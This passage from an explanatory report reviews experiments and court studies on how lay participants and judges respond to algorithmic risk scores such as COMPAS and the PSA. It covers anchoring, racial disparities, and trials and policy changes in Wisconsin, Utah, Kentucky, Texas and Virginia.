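Participants went above the score in 30 percent of their estimates for Black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants. Part of this difference seems to come from double counting. The tool had already used prior convictions to calculate the score, and participants who saw a long record went higher still. Black defendants in the data had longer records on average. Once the researchers accounted for the criminal record and other facts, a defendant's race had no significant association with whether participants went above the score.

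Green and Chen found the pattern again in a larger experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. In it, 1,156 participants estimated pretrial risk and 732 estimated whether borrowers would default. When the tool rated a defendant as higher risk than people did unaided, participants gave its score a weight of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. The loan data did not record race, so the researchers could not make the same comparison for borrowers.

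Fogliato and colleagues looked for the same difference and did not find it. Their tool used race as an input, unlike Green and Chen's tools, and their cases involved people sentenced in Pennsylvania rather than pretrial defendants from across the country. Either factor might explain the conflicting results, or the effect may be fragile.

### Scores that are wrong

In one experiment, researchers altered scores from COMPAS, the tool from the *Loomis* case, and asked online participants to rate the risk of 40 Florida defendants from short profiles. One group saw each defendant's real COMPAS score lowered by three points, and another saw it raised by three, within limits of 0 and 10. The profiles were otherwise identical. The average rating was 3.88 in the group with lowered scores and 5.96 in the group with raised ones. The displayed scores were never more than six points apart, so the difference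 in ratings was at least a third of the difference in displayed scores. The researchers' own index of this effect averaged 57 percent across defendants.

Only the displayed number differed, so it must have caused the gap. The gap may not be anchoring, though, because participants believed the scores were genuine COMPAS scores and so had some reason to take them seriously. But the experiment shows that people failed to cancel out the errors, even though they could see the defendant's age, charge and record on the same screen.

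The same researchers had first run an experiment with real scores and 225 participants. Participants were right 54.2 percent of the time without the score and 51.0 percent with it, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. Another group saw the score with a warning that COMPAS might disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk, modeled on those the Wisconsin court required in *Loomis*, and was right 53.5 percent of the time. Neither the score nor the warning made a statistically significant difference. The experiment does not support the court's faith in written warnings, though with 75 people in each group it could have missed a small benefit.

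Even an unaltered score is often far from what a defendant goes on to do. Green and Chen tested whether people relied less on less accurate scores. They ran ten tests, using five ways of presenting the score for both defendants and borrowers. People relied more on the more accurate scores in only one test, in which borrowers' scores came with an explanation. They relied more on the less accurate scores in three tests, and the other six showed no clear relationship.

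This is a harsh test because participants had little information that the tool had not already used, so they could hardly have known which scores to distrust. If a defendant with a 20 percent score is later arrested, there may have been nothing in the file to suggest it. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did find some sign of discernment, as their participants departed from the advice more often when a defendant's COMPAS score was near the middle of the scale, where a prediction is least certain. A score that is wrong because of a software fault or clerical mistake would leave more clues, and a later section covers whether working staff notice them.

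### Does estimating first reduce the pull?

Staff who commit to a view before they see the score, as Allegheny County's screeners did, may be less likely to change their minds. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by varying whether people made their own estimate before or after seeing the score.

Participants in one experiment read about people sentenced in Pennsylvania and predicted whether the police would arrest them again within three years. For 25 of these cases, participants had help from a tool that was right about 66 percent of the time. Researchers randomly assigned 260 participants to see the tool's score alongside the profile. The others made their own predictions first, then saw the score and could revise them.

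People who saw the score at once gave estimates that were, on average, 16.1 percentage points from it. Those who made an estimate before seeing the score began 18.8 points away and ended 13.3 points away. If people anchored on the score, the group that saw it at once should have finished closer. The result is more surprising because the other group could also have anchored on their own first estimates, which should have kept them further from the score.

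Both groups' yes-or-no predictions disagreed with the score in 34.6 percent of cases. Predictions were accurate 57.4 percent of the time among people who saw the score at once and 57.6 percent among those who estimated first. Estimating first brought people's percentage estimates closer to the score but barely changed the accuracy of their yes-or-no predictions.

The researchers suggest that people want to show they are contributing something. Someone who has already given an independent answer can comfortably accept the score, while someone who sees it from the start may depart from it to prove they are not just copying. Participants may also take being asked the same question twice as a hint that a different answer is expected. Those who estimated first said they had revised their percentages in 59 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for those who saw the score from the start, so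 estimating first may make people more aware of the score's influence even if it doesn't weaken it.

Green and Chen included the same procedure among their six conditions and got a more favorable result. Participants estimated the risk for 40 defendants or borrowers, and the researchers graded their estimates with the reward formula given earlier. The table shows the average for four of the conditions and for the risk score alone.

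| Condition | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Score shown with the profile | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own estimate first, then the score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Score shown, outcome revealed after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Score alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People who made their own estimate before seeing the tool's score were the most accurate in both settings, by a small margin. Even their initial estimates were better than those of people who never saw a score, which suggests that some of their advantage came from learning from the tool's scores on earlier cases.

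Across the conditions, average accuracy rose with how often people gave exactly the same answer as the tool, so they did not do better by resisting the score. Neither experiment shows any sign that estimating first protects people from a score's influence, and in one of them it clearly increased that influence.

Having people make their own estimate before they see the score may still be worthwhile for other reasons. In Green and Chen's experiment, estimating first cut the racial gap in how much weight people gave the score from 0.38 to 0.07. These figures are not fully comparable, because the researchers used each person's own first estimate as the starting point in this condition and a group average in the others. But another measure, which needs no starting point, also showed a smaller gap. When people simply saw the score, their departures from it were 2.3 percentage points harsher on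 Black defendants than on white defendants, and estimating first reduced this difference to 0.6 points.

Revealing the outcome after each case made participants' estimates worse. After the first case, many began to answer 0 or 100 percent, apparently because the feedback showed only whether the person had done harm. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that feedback had no effect on how often people changed their answers, although they had only 20 participants in each feedback condition.

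In both tests of having people estimate before seeing the score, participants had little private information. A screener who has spoken to a worried teacher may hold on to a first estimate more firmly than someone who has read a paragraph about a stranger. Recording the first estimate also lets an agency check later whether the score changed it, which is useful even if estimating first has no effect on the screener's judgment.

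Another possibility is to show the score less often. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) proposes a system that gives advice only when it is likely to help the user. To use such a system, an agency would need to know when its staff tend to be wrong, which is hard to learn from its own records because of the selective labels problem.

### What lay participants can show about judges

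Judges may well treat a score differently from online workers, because a judge who misjudges a defendant may jail a harmless person or release someone who then hurts a stranger, while an online worker who makes the same mistake loses a few cents.

To raise the stakes, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues paid people £0.20 for each correct answer and fined them for mistakes. This did not change how readily people followed the algorithm's advice. But those who faced the largest fines for failing to predict a future crime were about 11 percentage points more likely to predict one, even before they saw the advice.

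People followed the program more only when they were paid to agree with it. Payment roughly doubled the share of answers they changed, from 7.6 percent to between 14 and 16 percent. This is compliance rather than anchoring or learning, and an agency that asks staff to justify every override creates a similar incentive. However, these groups had only 20 members each, and losing 50 pence is not much like a judge's fear of a newspaper story about a defendant they released.

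The researchers also defend their choice of lay participants by arguing that judges differ in experience and in attitudes to jail, which would confuse the results. This is not very convincing, because randomly assigning judges to see the score or not should balance those differences across the groups, and a large enough sample would reduce the remaining noise. Recruiting that many judges would be difficult, though, because they are scarce and busy.

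Experiments with laypeople may overstate how much a score influences professionals. Green and Chen cite research in which people with more expertise were less willing to take advice, and a survey in which fewer than 10 percent of judges believed that a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could. Online participants can also be careless. Fogliato and colleagues found that half of all assessments took ten seconds or less, although their conclusion about anchoring held when they excluded the fast answers.

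Experts are also susceptible to anchoring. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments in which judges showed it when responding to written cases. In one, legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled low numbers gave about five months on average, and those who rolled high numbers gave about eight. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also note that lab participants receive a short list of relevant facts, whereas a judge has to find them among police reports, victim statements and other material of mixed value. A score might be more useful to a judge sorting through all that material, or the judge might just skim it along with the rest.

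Most of these experiments also asked participants for predictions rather than the kind of decisions judges make. In Fogliato and colleagues' Pennsylvania data, judges incarcerated 68 percent of people charged with drug felonies and 21 percent of those charged with drug misdemeanors, although the two groups' rearrest rates were almost the same, at 47 and 45 percent. The judges were evidently punishing the seriousness of the offense as well as trying to prevent future offenses. A score could therefore change a judge's estimate of risk but have little effect on the sentence.

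In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) asked 2,140 lay participants to make decisions about pretrial release and government loans. Seeing a risk score led participants to give risk more weight in those decisions.

Suppose two people agree that a defendant has a 30 percent chance of missing court. One has not seen a risk score, thinks mainly about the job the defendant would lose if jailed, and chooses release. The other has read a score, treats the 30 percent risk as the main issue, and chooses detention. Because their estimates are the same, a study that measured only predictions would miss the score's effect on the decision. Green and Chen warn that this shift toward weighing risk more heavily could widen racial disparities and would change public policy without democratic debate. They did not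 test public officials. Later sections cover evidence from child-protection workers and bank staff.

In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) gave 340 judges a written sentencing case and varied whether the defendant was poor or better off, and whether the file included a risk assessment. With the assessment, judges were less likely to choose incarceration for the better-off defendant and more likely to choose it for the poor one. Averaging the effect across all defendants could have hidden both changes.

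## How far judges' decisions move when they are shown a score

In real courts, judges shift their decisions modestly toward a risk score when they see one, and in several places the effect faded. The strongest evidence comes from two randomized trials of the PSA, in Wisconsin and Utah. Researchers have also compared decisions before and after courts in Kentucky, Texas and Virginia adopted a score. Those comparisons are less reliable because other things may have changed at the same time, but they show what happened once the score became routine.

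### Dane County: modest shifts and no change in crime

In Dane County, Wisconsin, people still in jail after an arrest normally get a hearing within two days. A court official called a commissioner chooses between a signature bond and cash bail. The commissioner has a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes hears from a defense lawyer about the defendant's job, family and how long the defendant has lived in the area.

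*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains how the court chose which cases came with a score. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and staff gave the commissioner the PSA printout when the number ended in an even digit. Nobody else knew which number was coming next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group.

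The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the researchers followed defendants for two years. In their final summary, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that commissioners moved modestly toward the recommendations. They give these figures for defendants with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6:

| Decision | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
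|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

The printout led judges to set cash bail instead of a signature bond for 13 in every 100 of these defendants, mostly in the lower amounts. The small rise in higher bail was not statistically significant. Lawyers on both sides could also see the printout, and a prosecutor would presumably mention a score of 5, so some of the shift may have come from the lawyers' arguments.

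Across all defendants, the harsher and more lenient changes could cancel out. Imai and colleagues analyzed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's first year. Judges gave signature bonds to 705 of 943 defendants without the PSA and 705 of 948 with it. Someone who looked only at the overall release rate might have concluded that judges ignored the PSA.

Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, did find a response in 2,262 arrests from the same year. When the commissioner had the printout, low-scoring defendants generally got easier terms than similar defendants did without it, and high-scoring defendants got harsher ones. The researchers called this change mild. They found a stronger effect on consistency, as bail types and amounts varied less with the printout. Consistency is valuable if it means treating similar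 defendants alike. But if the PSA's scores are wrong for some kind of defendant, commissioners who follow them more consistently will also repeat the error more often.

The PSA's effect may also differ between men and women. In the first-year data, 84 percent of women received a signature bond with the PSA and 79 percent without it, while the shares for men were 72 and 74 percent. Imai and colleagues treat their evidence on gender as only suggestive, and the data include just 400 women.

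The changes in bail had no detectable effect on what defendants did. In the full trial, 28 percent of defendants were arrested for or charged with a new crime when the commissioner had the PSA, and 27 percent when the commissioner did not. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant differences in new violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended, or racial fairness.

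The researchers offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. One is that the PSA was not very good at distinguishing risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, those scored as more likely to miss court did so only slightly more often. This comparison may slightly understate how well the PSA predicts missed hearings, because a high-scoring defendant who spends weeks in jail before paying bail has fewer chances to miss one.

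The other explanation is that bail itself deterred hardly anyone. The researchers estimated that the commissioner's decision would change the behavior of only about 5 percent of defendants, who would, for example, misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail.

If the 5 percent figure also holds for defendants with a score of 5, a rough calculation suggests that the PSA could have prevented little misconduct. If commissioners moved 13 in every 100 of these defendants to cash bail without knowing whom it would deter, they would prevent misconduct by 0.65 people per 100. Even if they knew exactly whom to choose, they could not prevent it in more than about 5 per 100. The trial could easily have missed an effect of less than one in a hundred, particularly if more lenient decisions for low-scoring defendants offset some of it.

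The flat crime figures are therefore weak evidence on whether commissioners used the score well, because if bail deters so few people, even a perfect score would not have reduced crime much. A later section covers whether their decisions became more accurate.

### Utah: harsh judges who moved toward release

In the Utah trial, judges decided from a file, without a hearing. Imai and colleagues analyzed 9,855 first arrests and found that judges were much harsher than the PSA. They kept each defendant in the same group throughout the trial, so a judge who saw the PSA after someone's first arrest would see it again after the next one. "Release" means that the judge did not require cash bail. The defendant could still have stayed in jail, for example because of an immigration hold or a breach of an earlier release.

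The results are easy to misread. When judges did not see the PSA, they set cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7 percent of cases. That sounds as if they disagreed with about half of the release recommendations, but the figure is a share of all cases, including those with no such recommendation. To find out how often judges agreed, the share they released has to be divided by the share for whom the tool recommended release:

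without the PSA: 13.3 / (13.3 + 52.7) = 20 percent

with the PSA: 18.0 / (18.0 + 46.1) = 28 percent

The same calculation works for the remaining cases:

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Release recommended, judge released | 13.3% of all cases | 18.0% of all cases |
| Release recommended, judge set bail | 52.7% of all cases | 46.1% of all cases |
| Release not recommended, judge released | 5.0% of all cases | 5.6% of all cases |
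| Release not recommended, judge set bail | 29.0% of all cases | 30.3% of all cases |
| Release rate when recommended | 20% | 28% |
| Release rate when not recommended | 15% | 16% |

Each half of the trial had more than 3,000 cases with a release recommendation, so the rise from 20 to 28 percent is unlikely to be due to chance.

Judges who did not see the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) released 20 percent of the people it would have recommended releasing and 15 percent of the others, a gap of only 5 percentage points. Seeing the PSA widened the gap to 12 points, almost entirely because judges released more of the people it recommended releasing. They could not have become much stricter with the others, since they were already setting bail for 85 percent of them.

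The judges overrode 72 percent of release recommendations even when they saw the PSA. They were hardly deferring to it, but the overrides aren't evidence of careful correction, because a judge who sets bail for four out of five people will override many recommendations whether they are right or wrong.

The Utah judges also seem to have moved less than online participants did. Their decisions conflicted with the PSA's recommendation in 57.7 percent of all cases when they were not shown the PSA and in 51.7 percent when they were. Seeing it therefore removed about a tenth of the disagreements, whereas seeing the program's prediction removed about a fifth in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' online experiment. The comparison is rough because those participants were predicting crimes and the judges were setting bail.

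Decisions moved toward the recommendation in both Utah and Dane County. The visible shift in Utah was toward leniency, whereas Dane County judges treated high-scoring defendants more harshly. Without the PSA, Dane County was already giving signature bonds to about three quarters of defendants, while Utah judges were releasing only 18 percent. Whether a score makes a court harsher or more lenient overall therefore depends on what its judges did before and on the policy the local framework attaches to each score.

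The size of the shift is harder to compare, because the 13-point fall in Dane County applies to people with one particular score, while the 8-point rise in Utah applies to everyone with a release recommendation. These figures therefore cannot show whether Utah's judges relied more on the PSA, though that would be reasonable to expect, since they did not hear from a lawyer.

A much earlier bail trial, which Ben-Michael and colleagues describe as the first randomized trial in law, found a far larger effect. A simple risk tool, combined with phone reminders for defendants, raised the share released without bail from 14 to 60 percent, with no significant change in missed court dates. The reminders may have mattered as much as the tool, since a judge has more reason to release a defendant who might forget a hearing if someone will call to remind them.

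### Kentucky and Texas: effects that faded

A 2011 law required Kentucky judges to consider a risk assessment when they set bail. In the following months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson that The Intercept (2020) describes. The rise was larger for defendants whom the tool rated as low or moderate risk. But judges "were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept, and by the beginning of 2016 more than half of the increase had disappeared.

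Because the law applied statewide, there are no unaffected Kentucky courts for comparison, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the risk assessment from that of other changes in the same period. Judges who released more people because of their scores may also have had a reason to give the scores less weight later. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) reports that Stevenson concluded missed court dates and pretrial crime had increased.

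Sloan and colleagues studied a more abrupt change in Travis County, Texas. Apart from a short pilot, the county had not used a research-based score before January 14, 2013. From that day, it scored more than three quarters of the people it booked into jail. The county hadn't publicized the date, so defendants who arrived just before it should have resembled those who arrived just after. The researchers compared the two groups on characteristics such as age, race, criminal history and the severity of the charge, and found no meaningful differences.

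The county used the Ohio Risk Assessment System's pretrial tool, which adds up points for age, missed court dates, earlier jail terms, employment, housing stability and drug abuse. A pretrial services officer interviewed the defendant and calculated the score. The officer often made a recommendation too, and passed it to the judge if it favored release. A change in the judge's decisions could therefore reflect the officer's opinion as well as the score.

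When the change took effect, the rate of release without a financial bond rose by about 3 to 5 percentage points, and the share of defendants who spent more than two days in jail before their case ended fell by about 3 points. To check whether these were ordinary fluctuations, the researchers repeated the analysis for 910 earlier dates on which no policy had changed. Releases rose by as much on only about 2 percent of those dates, and detention fell by as much on about 4 percent.

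The effect seemed to be two to three times larger for poor defendants, who are the most likely to stay in jail because they can't pay bail, but the difference could have been due to chance. Violent crime before trial did not increase. Nonviolent crime may have risen by about one percentage point, but that result depended on how the researchers set up the analysis.

After about two months, the release rate was back where it had started. Sloan and colleagues are less sure of this than of the initial jump, because their method only works close to the date of the change. Later, other changes in the county could also move the release rate. They suggest that judges and pretrial staff, who had received training around the time of the launch, paid close attention to the scores at first and then lost interest.

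Fading of this kind is hard to explain by anchoring alone. If seeing a score automatically shifts a judge's estimate, it should still do so in the third month, provided the judge still looks at it. Judges may have stopped looking at the score, or learned that it added little to the file. They may also have gone along with a new policy while people were watching, without ever changing their minds. Release rates can't distinguish among these explanations.

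### Virginia: different sentences, but no less crime

Virginia began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, after abolishing parole and lengthening sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, the state wanted to divert a quarter of its nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. It built a points table that scored people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offenses on facts such as age, gender, employment, marital status and criminal record. The sentencing commission set the cutoff for diversion so that the lowest-scoring quarter would fall below it.

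According to Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), judges saw a check mark beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet if an offender scored below the cutoff. The score itself was on a later page. Virginia's sentencing guidelines are voluntary, but a judge who departs from them must explain why in writing. The check mark made diversion count as following the guidelines, so a judge who chose it did not have to write an explanation.

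People just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. As with the AFST's threshold, the jump at the cutoff suggests that judges were complying with the recommendation, though fewer than half of the offenders recommended for diversion received it.

Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and lawyers could use the scores while they negotiated. When a plea deal fixed the sentence, the prosecutor may have responded to the check mark before the judge did, so the effect on sentences may not come from judges alone.

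Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing changes in sentencing for eligible offenders with changes for people whose offenses or records made them ineligible. Low-scoring offenders got shorter sentences and high-scoring ones got longer sentences, but total incarceration stayed the same. The researchers found no robust evidence that crime fell, as it should have if judges were now imprisoning riskier people and sparing safer ones.

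One reason was how judges treated young offenders. The tool counted youth as a strong predictor of future crime, while judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for mercy. Use of the tool raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and the length of their sentences by 12 percent, relative to older offenders. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53 percent.

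By overriding the tool, judges prevented most of the harm it would have done to young offenders. They were not correcting its mistakes, because young offenders were more likely to reoffend. A study that measured only prediction would therefore count those overrides as errors.

The researchers found no statewide effect on racial disparities, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. But disparities grew in the courts where the recommendation had the most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high score. The second pattern, called selective adherence, resembles what Green and Chen found in their online experiments.

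Stevenson and Doleac also considered whether the decision had too little effect on crime for better choices to matter, as may have been the case with bail in Dane County. In Virginia, incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, so judges who chose better could have prevented some crime. The difficulty of predicting reoffending was a more serious limitation. Even the researchers' own model explained less than 3 percent of the variation in who reoffended. It could still sort many people into higher and lower risk, but judges may already have known much of the information it provided.

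Virginia used a separate tool for sex offenders that could only make the recommended sentence harsher. It raised the top of the guideline range by 50, 100 or 300 percent as an offender's score passed successive cutoffs. Offenders just above a cutoff got sentences 34 percent longer than those just below it, but average sentences for rape fell after Virginia introduced the tool.

Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover. Judges told them in interviews that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for imprisoning someone who would not have reoffended. A judge with a low score on file can share the blame if the person released reoffends. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is correct, judges were using the score to protect themselves as much as to inform their decisions.

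Judges appeared to use the nonviolent tool less over time, which the researchers take as a sign that judges did not find it useful. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) still find no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

### How exposure and habit change what a trial measures

A trial that shows judges the score in half of their cases may not reveal what would happen if they saw it in all of them. One reason, noted earlier, is that judges may apply the PSA's criteria in cases without a printout. Another, given by Raji and Liu (2025) in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, is that a judge who wants to treat all defendants alike may ignore a score that is available for only some of them.

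They model a judge who follows the recommendation more readily after seeing more scores. When the judge's own view differs from the recommendation:

chance of following it = *b* + *a* × share of earlier cases with a score

Here *b* is the judge's starting tendency to follow the recommendation, and *a* is how much that tendency grows with exposure. Suppose *b* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.4, and that the recommendation is stricter than the judge would be in 20 of every 100 cases and never more lenient. A judge who sees the score in half of all cases follows the recommendation in 40 percent of disagreements, which changes 8 of every 100 decisions where the score appears. If the judge always sees the score, those figures rise to 60 percent and 12 decisions. The trial would therefore understate the effect of full adoption by a third.

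The error can also go the other way. Judges may respond to only a limited number of warnings, particularly if the county has few jail beds or supervision officers. Suppose the chance that a judge follows a recommendation they disagree with starts at 0.6 and falls by 0.4 times the share of earlier cases in which the judge saw a high-risk score. If half of all scores are high-risk, a judge in the trial sees a high-risk score in a quarter of cases, so the chance is 0.5. After full adoption, the judge sees one in half of cases, and the chance falls to 0.4. With the same 20 disagreements, the score changes 10 decisions per 100 in the trial but only 8 after full adoption.

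Judges might also lose trust in the score as they see it turn out wrong. In bail cases they would mostly notice its false negatives, because pretrial misconduct can only be observed among defendants who are released (the selective labels problem).

Raji and Liu tested how much the distribution of scores among judges could matter by simulating the decisions of several hypothetical judges from the Dane County data. In one version, judges ignored the PSA unless they saw it in at least 60 percent of cases. Changing the distribution then changed the measured effect as much as tenfold for nonwhite women, but made little difference for white men. These results depend on the assumed threshold, and nobody has shown that real judges have one.

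Imai and colleagues tested whether the printout in one case affected decisions in others in the Dane County data, and found no sign that it did. Raji and Liu argue that the test could not have detected the problem they describe, because it checked whether the order of cases with and without a printout mattered. If a judge responds to the overall share of cases with a printout, that share stays at one half however the cases are shuffled.

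A better design would randomly assign some judges to see the score in every case and others never to see it. But judges differ a great deal, so the trial would need many of them for a fair comparison. According to Raji and Liu, a single judge made all the decisions in the first-year Dane County data.

The before-and-after studies give some reason to doubt that judges respond more to scores when they see them more often. Travis County provided scores for most defendants, but the scores stopped influencing decisions within months. Virginia's courts used the nonviolent tool in about 70 percent of cases that appeared eligible, and its influence also declined. Both declines fit better with judges losing interest or trust in the scores, though frequent exposure might have slowed them.

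Habit also makes trial results harder to interpret, because researchers normally report one average for the whole trial. If the effect is 12 percentage points in the first six months and 2 points in the next two years, the average for a thirty-month trial with a steady flow of cases will be 4 points, which was not the true effect in either period. Researchers can avoid this by comparing cases with and without a score separately for each month. This would also test fading better than a before-and-after study, since a new law or a change in policing would affect both groups. In Travis County, an evaluation that stopped after two months would have found a clear increase in releases, and one that began in the third month would probably have found none.

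## Why judges follow some recommendations and override others

When a court adds a recommendation to a risk score, it tells judges what the court or legislature wants and gives them something to cite in their defense if a released defendant commits a crime. Stevenson and Doleac suspected that Virginia judges used low scores as political cover, but they could not test the idea. Kentucky's 2011 bail law allows a test because judges there already had the risk predictions when the legislature added recommendations.

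### A recommendation without new information

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), the economist Alex Albright studied about 131,000 Kentucky bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. Kentucky had assessed defendants' risk before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, and it used the same points table throughout the study period. A pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, added up the points and phoned a judge within 24 hours of the booking. The judge could learn whether the defendant's risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24), but not the number of points, and decided within a few minutes.

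Starting June 8, 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk."

The law did not change how officers calculated risk. If judges used the recommendation only as information, their decisions should not have changed, since it indicated only that a defendant was low or moderate risk. Instead, the share of these defendants released without money bail, initially 31 percent, rose by 15 percentage points relative to the change for high-risk defendants. Albright found an increase at every score from 0 to 13.

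The legislature was asking judges for a large change, because it recommended release without money bail in 90 percent of cases and judges in the state had been granting it to only 32 percent of defendants. Even after that share rose, judges overrode more than half of the recommendations. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got out of jail rose by only 4 percentage points, when full compliance would have raised it by 37.

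The 15-point increase probably overstates the effect of the recommendation alone. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had previously been free to ignore, so some may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright corrected for this by using the exact points, which the judges never saw.

A defendant with 13 points got a recommendation and one with 14 did not, although their risk was almost the same. After the law took effect, the rate of release without money bail was 12.7 percentage points higher just below that cutoff than just above it. Part of the gap came from the label, because judges heard "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other. Another part came from criminal records, because defendants just above the cutoff were more likely to have a felony conviction. But both of those differences had existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points,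 so Albright subtracted the earlier gap from the later one:

12.7 − 6.5 = 6.2 percentage points

This would be the effect of the recommendation alone if judges had always heard the risk level. To estimate how often they had, Albright used the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If the label had the same effect whenever judges heard it, they heard it in about 80 percent of cases before the law (7.9 / 9.9).

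In the other 20 percent, judges started hearing the label and the recommendation at the same time, so some of the 6.2 points belongs to the label:

recommendation effect = 6.2 − 0.2 × label effect

The label effect can't have been larger than about 8.1 percentage points, because 80 percent of it could not exceed the earlier gap of 6.5 points. The recommendation effect therefore lies between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Among defendants with a score of 14, 16 percent were being released without money bail, so the recommendation raised the rate by roughly 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the cutoff.

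Albright also ran a simpler check on people who faced only a misdemeanor charge and had no points. Any judge could see that these defendants were low risk, so the label gave judges no new information. Their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

The main weakness is that Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, so the estimates of the earlier gaps are imprecise. The law was also about 150 pages long. One provision directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offenses, and Albright excluded those offenses. Any other provision that affected lower-risk defendants more than high-risk ones could still distort the result.

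### Protection from blame

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made it cheaper for a judge to be wrong. The model assumes that judges care about their reputations and weigh two costs:

cost of release = chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct

cost of bail = chance of detention × cost of detaining someone

Suppose a defendant has a 20 percent chance of committing misconduct if released, and the judge would receive 10 units of blame for it. Release would therefore bring the judge 2 units of blame on average. Suppose also that bail has a 60 percent chance of keeping the defendant in jail, and the judge considers a detention as bad as 2.5 units of blame. Bail is then as bad as 1.5 units on average, so the judge sets bail. If the legislature recommends release and takes some of the blame, so that the judge's share falls from 10 units to 7, release brings only 1.4 units on average.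 The judge now releases the defendant, even though their view of the risk hasn't changed.

The model also assumes that nobody blames a judge when a defendant on money bail commits a crime, because setting bail looks like the right decision. The selective labels problem affects politics as well as research, because voters can see a judge's mistaken releases but not needless detentions.

Albright offers anecdotes in support. Judges in New York City reportedly told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail later killed someone, and critics could point out that the bail did not match the risk assessment.

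Wanting to avoid blame would explain the Kentucky results well, but so would other motives. Judges may have respected the legislature's wishes, or accepted its view of how much risk is tolerable. In the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright writes more generally that recommendations seem to change "the cost of certain decisions." An experiment could separate these motives by showing judges the recommendation in every case but entering it in the public file in only a random half of cases. Judges who wanted protection from blame would follow it more often when the public could see it, while judges who deferred to the legislature would follow it equally often either way.

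Fear of blame can also lead judges to use scores selectively. Between July 2022 and July 2023, the sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) mainly found that judges cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. This helped them manage the conflicting demands of getting through large caseloads with few resources, protecting the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions, and following the law under public scrutiny.

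This seems to contradict the Kentucky study, in which a recommendation made judges more lenient, but protection from blame could explain both. A judge who wants to detain defendants can cite a high score as an objective reason and leave a low score unmentioned, since few people will ask why a defendant stayed in jail. Kentucky's recommendation was harder to ignore because it came from the legislature and judges had to give a reason for overriding it.

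If judges decide first and then use the score to support the decision, the score has not changed the decision. That would be neither anchoring nor learning, although a researcher who counted how often decisions matched high scores could mistake it for either. Esthappan's interviews can show how judges explain their use of scores, but not how often a score changed an outcome.

Judges' own accounts may also be unreliable. In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 79 percent of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendation. That may be true in some courts, but it was not true for lower-risk defendants in Kentucky. Esthappan supplemented the interviews with 50 hours of observation in one court and conversations with 46 pretrial officers, prosecutors and public defenders, which provides some check on what the judges said.

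### Overrides before the case reaches a judge

Pretrial officers can change a recommendation before a judge sees it. For *Overriding (In)justice* (2024), Sarah Riley interviewed 74 people who work in the pretrial system and visited eight jurisdictions. Most of the interviews were in Virginia, where 35 agencies use the same pretrial tool. The tool produces a risk level, and a chart combines that level with the type of charge to recommend release or detention. This pretrial tool is separate from the sentencing tools that Stevenson and Doleac studied.

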